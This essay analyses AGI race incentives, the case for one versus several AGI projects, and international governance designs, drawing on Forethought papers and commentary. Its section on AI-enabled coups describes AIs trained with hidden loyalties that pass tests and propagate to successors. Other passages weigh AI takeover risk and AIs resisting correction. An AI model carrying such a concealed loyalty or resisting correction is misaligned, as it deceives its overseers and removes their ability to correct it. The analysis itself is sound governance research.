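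A few months earlier, in February 2026, Anthropic had made its policy more dependent on competition. It dropped a promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). This is almost exactly how the leader behaves in the two-team model, where the size of its lead determines how careful it can be.

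Its chief executive has since asked for help in changing those incentives. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for slower development of AI capabilities to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, then coordination within the industry, and then cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. As Fudenberg and Koh recount, Hassabis and Elon Musk also voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, urging the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

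Evaluators inside the companies might help with pacing as well as safety, because they could shorten the time a powerful model stays secret. But this would work only if competitors or a regulator learned what the evaluators found, not just the company itself.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, so Gan expects it not to slow the race.

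Gan thinks audits could lower the risk of catastrophe by getting companies to do more safety work, but in his model the companies offset part of the gain by racing harder. If every laboratory devoted 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the racing laboratories would raise the share they devote to capability from 50% to 75%, and the modeled chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. The same safety share under a common rule on speed would lower it to 4.1%. The model can't measure how well audits work, and an audit that caught a dangerous AI model before release might reduce the risk by more than these figures suggest.

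Under the accord, the companies meet regularly to set standards, and the law firm Crowell & Moring has warned that this may raise antitrust concerns. A common limit on speed would raise greater concerns because competitors would be agreeing to hold back a product. Companies that wanted such a limit might therefore need the government to impose or at least permit it.

None of these promises binds China. On 25 September, after President Trump met President Xi, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange is due by November. A working channel could help either government tell an accident from an attack, which would make mistaken retaliation less likely. It would do much less to reveal how capable the other side's unreleased systems are,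 which the two governments would need to know to agree on pace.

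## One AGI project or several

A government could end the race between its own AI companies by merging them or by closing all but the leader. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Davidson and Hadshar ask what would change if the United States did this. They use "Western" to mean almost the same as "American" because they expect AGI to arrive too soon for anyone outside the United States and China to build it first. They count development as centralised only if one project does all the pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Companies that need a regulator's permission for each large training run would still count as separate projects.

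### Racing and speed

A merged project has no domestic competitor to beat, so it can spend more time on safety. Davidson and Hadshar think this gain may be smaller than it seems, since teams inside the project could still compete and a regulator could restrain separate companies. Competition can also help safety, because companies look for flaws in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and may build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

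The evidence for these benefits is thin. A commenter on the paper had seen no such "race to the top" in the previous year, because companies had shared little safety research that was useful in products. Months later, the commenter noted that several companies had released models that lied, and that people kept using them because they were more capable. One of the paper's two writers agreed that this counted slightly against their view. The writer had also become more worried about racing, but still thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

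How a single American project would affect the race with China depends mostly on the American lead. A country that is far ahead has room to slow down near the end, so faster American development could make the race less intense. Pooling computing power should speed up that development. If three equal companies merged, the new project would have three times as much computing power as each had before. At the tenfold yearly growth in effective training compute that MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, that would be a one-time gain of just under six months of progress.

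China might respond by merging its own companies. If it pooled two equal companies, it would gain about three and a half months, and the American lead would grow by only two months. If bureaucracy then delayed the American project by three months, the lead would be shorter than before the merger. China might also try to slow the United States down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. And if politicians had promoted the American merger as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to pause at the critical moment, even with a comfortable lead.

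One commenter thought the most important effect of merging AGI projects would be to slow progress massively. The Manhattan Project may not be a counterexample, because it began when hardly anyone in the West was working on a bomb. The commenter preferred the comparison with fusion research, where supporters of one large reactor design, the tokamak, won most of the government funding for about half a century. Others replied that fusion had mainly lacked better magnets, materials and computers. That may be true, but another commenter estimated that about half of today's fusion companies use other designs from the 1960s, which researchers could have explored earlier.

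Management matters too, because progress depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data and experiments. The best-run of several companies will probably make better decisions than one merged project would. But one project is easier to stop, since fewer people have to agree, and it could investigate a warning sign without losing ground to a domestic competitor.

### Security against theft

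A merged project would have fewer systems to defend, more money to defend them, and probably the government's best security experts. It would also attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready.

A commenter used invented numbers to illustrate the advantage of a single target. In the example, a thief has a 50% chance of stealing the model from one merged project. With three separate projects, the thief divides the effort and has a 33% chance against each, which gives a 1 − 0.67³, or 70%, chance of at least one success. Three projects would be at least as secure as the merged one only if the chance of theft from each were about 21% or less. The calculation assumes that the three attempts are independent and that the three models are equally worth stealing.

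One of the writers replied that security only needs to be good enough, not the best possible. This writer expected that the American government could bring two to five projects up to the fourth level of the five-level security scale, and maybe the fifth. If that reduced each project's chance of theft to 5%, the chance of at least one theft across three projects would be 14%, which is higher than for a single project but perhaps tolerable.

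A merged project could also be much bigger than the companies it replaced. In the writers' example, three companies with 100 employees each become a government project with 1,000. If we also assume that each employee independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the model, which is not part of their example, the chance of at least one leak is 26% across the three companies and 63% for the merged project.

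Another commenter objected that a fair comparison must hold the AI's capability fixed, arguing that a given model is equally useful to a thief whoever built it and that a merged project would guard it better. Davidson and Hadshar answered that the merger itself would change China's behaviour, by suggesting that AGI matters above all else and that the United States means to dominate. The commenter found this plausible, but noted that governments might merge projects to make AI safe rather than to beat China. Davidson and Hadshar thought that much less likely.

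They conclude that merging the projects would probably do more to protect models from weaker thieves than from China, which is unusually capable and would have more reason than before to keep trying to steal them.

### Concentration of power

Merging AGI projects into one concentrates power. The merged project gains the resources of its former competitors, and the country loses the outsiders best able to recognise misconduct. The project also has less reason to sell its best systems. A commenter pointed out that a monopoly could still make a lot of money by selling them. However, it could earn much of that money by selling weaker models at high prices and keeping the strongest for itself. The merged project would also work more closely with the government, because a president can give one project more attention than five.

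A well-designed project could offset some of this by letting many companies sell its models, publishing its risk analyses, and accepting a ban on political lobbying. But a monopoly, unlike a company with competitors, doesn't need to offer good products to survive, so it will offer them only while these policies last.

Forethought tentatively concludes that merging AGI projects would probably be harmful on balance because it would concentrate power. It calls the question very unclear and says people shouldn't be confident that merging would be good. The conclusion could be wrong if the government can't secure several projects, if regulation fails to restrain them, or if China would barely respond to a merger. Forethought also thinks that getting a good version of either arrangement matters much more than choosing between one project and several.

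The paper argues that two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. It is responding to people who consider the debate pointless because they expect rising costs to leave only one project. A government that wants control can also use contracts and partnerships without merging projects.

### How a small group could use AI to seize power

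The danger that weighs most in this conclusion is a coup. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI could remove the main obstacle to one, which is that nobody can take over a country without many other people's help. A president who orders troops to close parliament needs soldiers to obey, officials to keep the ministries running, and everyone involved to keep quiet beforehand. Three developments would weaken this protection:

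1. **AI workers replace people who could refuse.** If AI systems run the drones, the police databases and the ministries, and they obey whoever is in charge, an illegal order no longer needs willing soldiers or clerks.
2. **Systems carry hidden loyalties.** Somebody with access to training could make an AI serve one person while it behaves normally in tests. If that AI then helps to build its successors, it can pass the loyalty on until an army or government unknowingly depends on it.
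3. **A few people have exclusive access.** Leaders of a company or government could use the best AI for hacking, weapons design or political strategy before anyone else has anything comparable.

Having several projects is most helpful for preventing exclusive access, because rivals have similar systems and a reason to sell them. This protection fails if one project pulls far ahead, or if the government keeps every company's best model for itself.

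Having several projects also makes hidden loyalties easier to find, since more experts can examine the systems and have a reason to expose a competitor. But there are also more projects in which to plant one, and hard competition gives executives an excuse to skip checks. If each project has a 5% chance of containing a hidden loyalty, and a lone project's checks catch half of these, the chance that one goes undetected is 2.5%. With three projects, the checks have to catch about 83% to keep the chance of any going undetected at 2.5%.

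Having several AGI projects rather than one does almost nothing to prevent a coup carried out with obedient AI workers. A government that buys drones from three companies is no safer if all the drones obey the same commander without question. Protection has to come instead from rules about what the AI systems will refuse to do, and from keeping people in jobs where their refusal could stop a coup.

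A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that a human coup would make it easier for AI to take over. The plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use people to keep it under control. If the AI then handed them that power, that would be evidence that alignment was working, but if it kept the power, they would have already removed the people who might have resisted it. Measures against coups may therefore also reduce the risk of AI takeover.

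### The case for fewer projects

People who worry most about misaligned AI want fewer projects for the reason Dewey gave, that each one adds to the risk of catastrophe. A commenter on the paper added that attack is easier than defence, because people are fragile and easy to threaten. If so, an aligned AI might not protect anyone from a misaligned one that arrives three months later. On this view, the world should build as few such AIs as possible and use any aligned one to improve the odds before building another.

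One of the writers replied that one good project might instead make the others safe. It could find an alignment method and share it, show by experiment that ordinary training produces power-seeking AI, or prove that careful development can be profitable. The writer would rather have five projects, two of which have solved alignment, than one project with a 40% chance of solving it. The commenter doubted that companies would share valuable secrets with competitors, and estimated that the three achievements, if they happened, would have a 75%, 30% and 20% chance, respectively, of meaningfully changing the risk.

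The two positions give very different results for the same projects. In this illustration, each project has an independent chance of solving alignment:

| Chance for each project | One project | Three, if one success protects everyone | Three, if one failure ruins everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 40% | 78% | 6% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.9% | 73% |

Someone unsure which column applies should prefer three projects if the probability that one success is enough exceeds 37% in the first row, 47% in the second and 63% in the third. Extra attempts are therefore most valuable when alignment is hard, provided that failed attempts do little damage. The number of projects matters less if they use similar methods, as with parallel research.

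The writer thought one good project would easily outweigh the bad ones at present and for the next few years, but that this could reverse once AI could design civilisation-ending weapons. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 partly support the claim that evidence of danger changes behaviour, but neither company had solved alignment for the other.

Separate companies also feel pressure to cut back on safety, and in the race models this pressure grows with each extra competitor. A strict regulator could relieve it by deciding who may train which model, though the first commenter would call that centralisation too. The difference between regulation and a single project still matters for coups, because a regulator that can forbid a training run doesn't own the model.

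### Alignment difficulty and the size of the lead

Another commenter noted that the conclusion against merging seems to depend on a low estimate of the chance that AI takes over. Concentrated human power is a danger only if people keep control of their AI. Davidson and Hadshar put the risk from misalignment below 10% and acknowledge that they haven't modelled the trade-off.

A rough model shows how much the estimate matters. With several projects, AI takes over with some probability, and if it doesn't, there is a 2% chance that a small group seizes power. Merging removes part of the takeover risk but makes a coup more likely. If both outcomes are equally bad, merging is better only when the original takeover risk is above these levels:

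| Share of takeover risk that merging removes | Coup risk rises from 2% to 5% | Coup risk rises from 2% to 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 6% | 19% |
| A fifth | 14% | 36% |
| A twentieth | 39% | 69% |

The size of the lead over China largely determines which row applies. With a two-year lead, a merged project could stop for a year to work on alignment, while separate companies might use up the two years racing each other. With a two-month lead, neither arrangement leaves much time for a pause, so merging removes little risk. Merging also removes little risk if a regulator could make separate companies pause together.

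The case for merging is strongest when the lead over foreign projects is long, regulation is weak, and alignment is hard enough to need a long pause but not so hard that the pause would be wasted. If alignment turns out to be easy, most of the remaining danger comes from the people who control the AI, which favours several projects. A human dictatorship and an AI dictatorship may not be equally bad, but Davidson and Hadshar don't find it obvious which would be worse.

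### Institutional designs

Between a private monopoly and an unregulated race there are several other ways to organise AGI development:

| Design | Who builds | Who decides | Who benefits | Main check on abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project | One government project | Government, with a safety board | Mainly the host country | Board approval, pauses and internal audit |
| "Intelsat for AGI" | Companies under contract to a coalition | The United States on most matters, a supermajority on major ones | Investors, members and cooperative non-members | Kill switches and divided model weights |
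| One trainer, many sellers | One project trains, more than five companies adapt and sell | The trainer's overseers | Customers, through competition | A ban on the trainer doing anything else |
| Open global investment | One or more companies | Company boards, within government rules | Shareholders in many countries | Corporate governance and limits on expropriation |
| Separate companies, common rules | Several companies | Companies, with permission for large training runs | Customers and shareholders | Rivals, auditors and a regulator |

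*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how to make a national AGI project safer if the United States merges its AI projects, but takes no position on whether it should. The main proposal is for Congress to give a civilian board of technical experts the power to forbid a training run or an internal use of a model. At each major stage, the project's engineers would need a supermajority of the board to approve their safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough to proceed.

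Any member of the technical staff could immediately halt a training run, much as Toyota's assembly workers can stop production, but longer pauses would need increasingly senior approval. Staff who disagreed with a decision could take it anonymously to an expert panel through a representative. One team would estimate the risks and others would manage them, so that people who wanted to continue didn't also decide how dangerous that was.

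The project would also have to report on dangerous capabilities each time its effective compute grew by a set factor. OpenAI's safety framework at the time required tests at every doubling, while Google DeepMind's required them at every sixfold increase. Over a hundredfold increase, OpenAI's rule would require six sets of tests and Google DeepMind's would require two.

A single project could apply one set of limits without fear that a domestic competitor would undercut them. But Hastings-Woodhouse leaves concentration of power outside the paper's scope and would confine the board to technical safety as far as possible. Such a board could correctly certify that an AI does what its operators want, even if they want to use it to keep a president in office illegally.

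Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project. Other countries could invest, and those that stayed out but stopped training frontier models would get access to AI, a share of the equity and a promise to respect their sovereignty.

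Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes a plan in which the United States would hold 52% of the equity in an international AGI project, the other founders 15%, and cooperative countries 10%. Countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but company shares would carry no votes. The plan gives other countries a say in only a few decisions, to make it less bureaucratic and easier for the United States to accept. The United States could settle ordinary questions alone, but major ones, such as whose values to align the AI with or when to release it, would need two thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders.

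The second condition, the founders' rule, matters because ordinary share sales could otherwise remove the limit on American power. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5%, and could reach two thirds alone. The draft treaty attached to the proposal mentions only the two-thirds vote, not the founders' rule.

The proposal supplements voting with physical and technical safeguards. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founding government would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows it, each founder would also hold part of the key to the encrypted model weights, and at least six would have to agree to unlock them. This protects a stored copy better than a model in use, because the computers running a model normally need its weights unencrypted.

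MacAskill concedes in the footnotes to his Forethought proposal, *An international project to develop AGI*, that the United States might refuse the kill switches. He offers a weaker version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the United States then seized the project, it could lose half the computing power, which would set it back about three and a half months at the growth rate used earlier. He has also become more hesitant about any international project, because he now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion would be mild and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment.

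Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* shows that such a project can work for a commercially and strategically important technology. But Intelsat faced competition from domestic satellite systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, which contributed to its privatisation in 2001. An AGI project that banned training outside the project would be protected from this kind of competition.

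China could join the project, but not as a founder. Davidson and Hadshar think the argument for combining American and Chinese projects is probably stronger than the one for merging American projects, because the US government can regulate American companies but no one has authority over both countries. But they think the two governments are very unlikely to agree to combine their projects.

Davidson and Hadshar suggest a single project that does only pre-training, safety testing and the work these require. It would have to share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt them and compete for customers. Within the West, this would end the race to train larger models and still give people wide access. However, the project would always have the newest model first, and the companies would depend on it for the next one. If it used AI to speed up its own research, as it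 probably would, it could gain a great deal of power without selling anything.

Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes keeping AGI development in one or more companies and encouraging people around the world to buy shares in them. The companies would have stronger corporate governance and work within a framework set by government, with protection against expropriation and further international agreements where feasible. Bostrom considers this more inclusive and practical than a new Manhattan Project or Intelsat, especially if AGI is close.

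Letting foreigners buy shares in the leading company is probably the quickest design to start, because companies and stock markets already exist. It also gives foreigners a reason to want that company to succeed. But people with no savings can't buy shares, and a shareholder in Kenya gets a dividend but no control over whom the AI obeys. Protection from expropriation is also weakest when investors most need it, because the host government has most reason to seize a company just when its AI becomes decisive.

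Separate companies could develop AGI under common rules. A central body would have to approve any training run for a significantly more capable AI, outside auditors would check the companies' safety work, and rivals would continue to watch each other. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for outside auditors but gives no one the power to block a training run. This design preserves the largest number of independent centres of power. It needs a competent regulator, but a government that couldn't provide one probably couldn't run a good national project either.

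### Promises that have to survive success

All five designs depend on promises about what the leading project will do once it is powerful. It can promise to share profits, obey its board and respect other countries, but those who rely on those promises may have no way to enforce them later. Forethought asks what would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks "once it has huge amounts of power".

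Suppose a project promises to give away half its gains, and keeping the promise means giving up 50. If it broke the promise today, it would lose 80, because its chip suppliers would stop deliveries and many staff would leave. Later, when AI designs its chips and does most of the staff's work, it would lose only 10 by breaking the promise. The founders may have been sincere, but the project's later leaders face a different choice and may be different people.

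Outsiders can avoid some of this problem by getting what they need in advance instead of relying on a promise. If a safeguard is something the project could later refuse at little cost, it has to exist before the advantage does. This applies to at least five safeguards:

1. **Checks for hidden loyalties**, including outside access to training records. Once a disloyal system has helped to build its successors, nobody may have a trustworthy AI to check them with.
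2. **Limits on whom the AI obeys**, so that it refuses to help anyone seize power. Several independent people should have to approve any change, since whoever controls training could otherwise remove the limit.
3. **Divided control** of the chips and model weights, with working kill switches that people have tested.
4. **Legal powers** for boards, auditors and whistleblowers. A legislature can create these more easily before the project has the means to influence it.
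5. **Access for others** to systems nearly as good as the best.

The second safeguard can conflict with alignment work. An AI that resists improper orders might also resist proper correction, especially if its developers have made a mistake and it mistakes the correction for an improper order. Requiring several people to approve changes is a compromise that keeps correction possible while making secret changes harder.

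Davidson and Hadshar suggest requiring the leading project to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. Rivals would be about a year behind if effective compute grew tenfold a year, and six months behind if growth rose to a hundredfold a year. However, a tenfold difference in compute might still be decisive once growth is that fast, and each sale would give another organisation a model that it could misuse or thieves could steal.

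Other questions, such as the permanent voting rules, can wait if the parties keep enough bargaining power to settle them later. Forethought's draft treaty sets temporary arrangements and calls for permanent ones within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. By then, the smaller members might have lost bargaining power because the country they were negotiating with no longer needed their chips.
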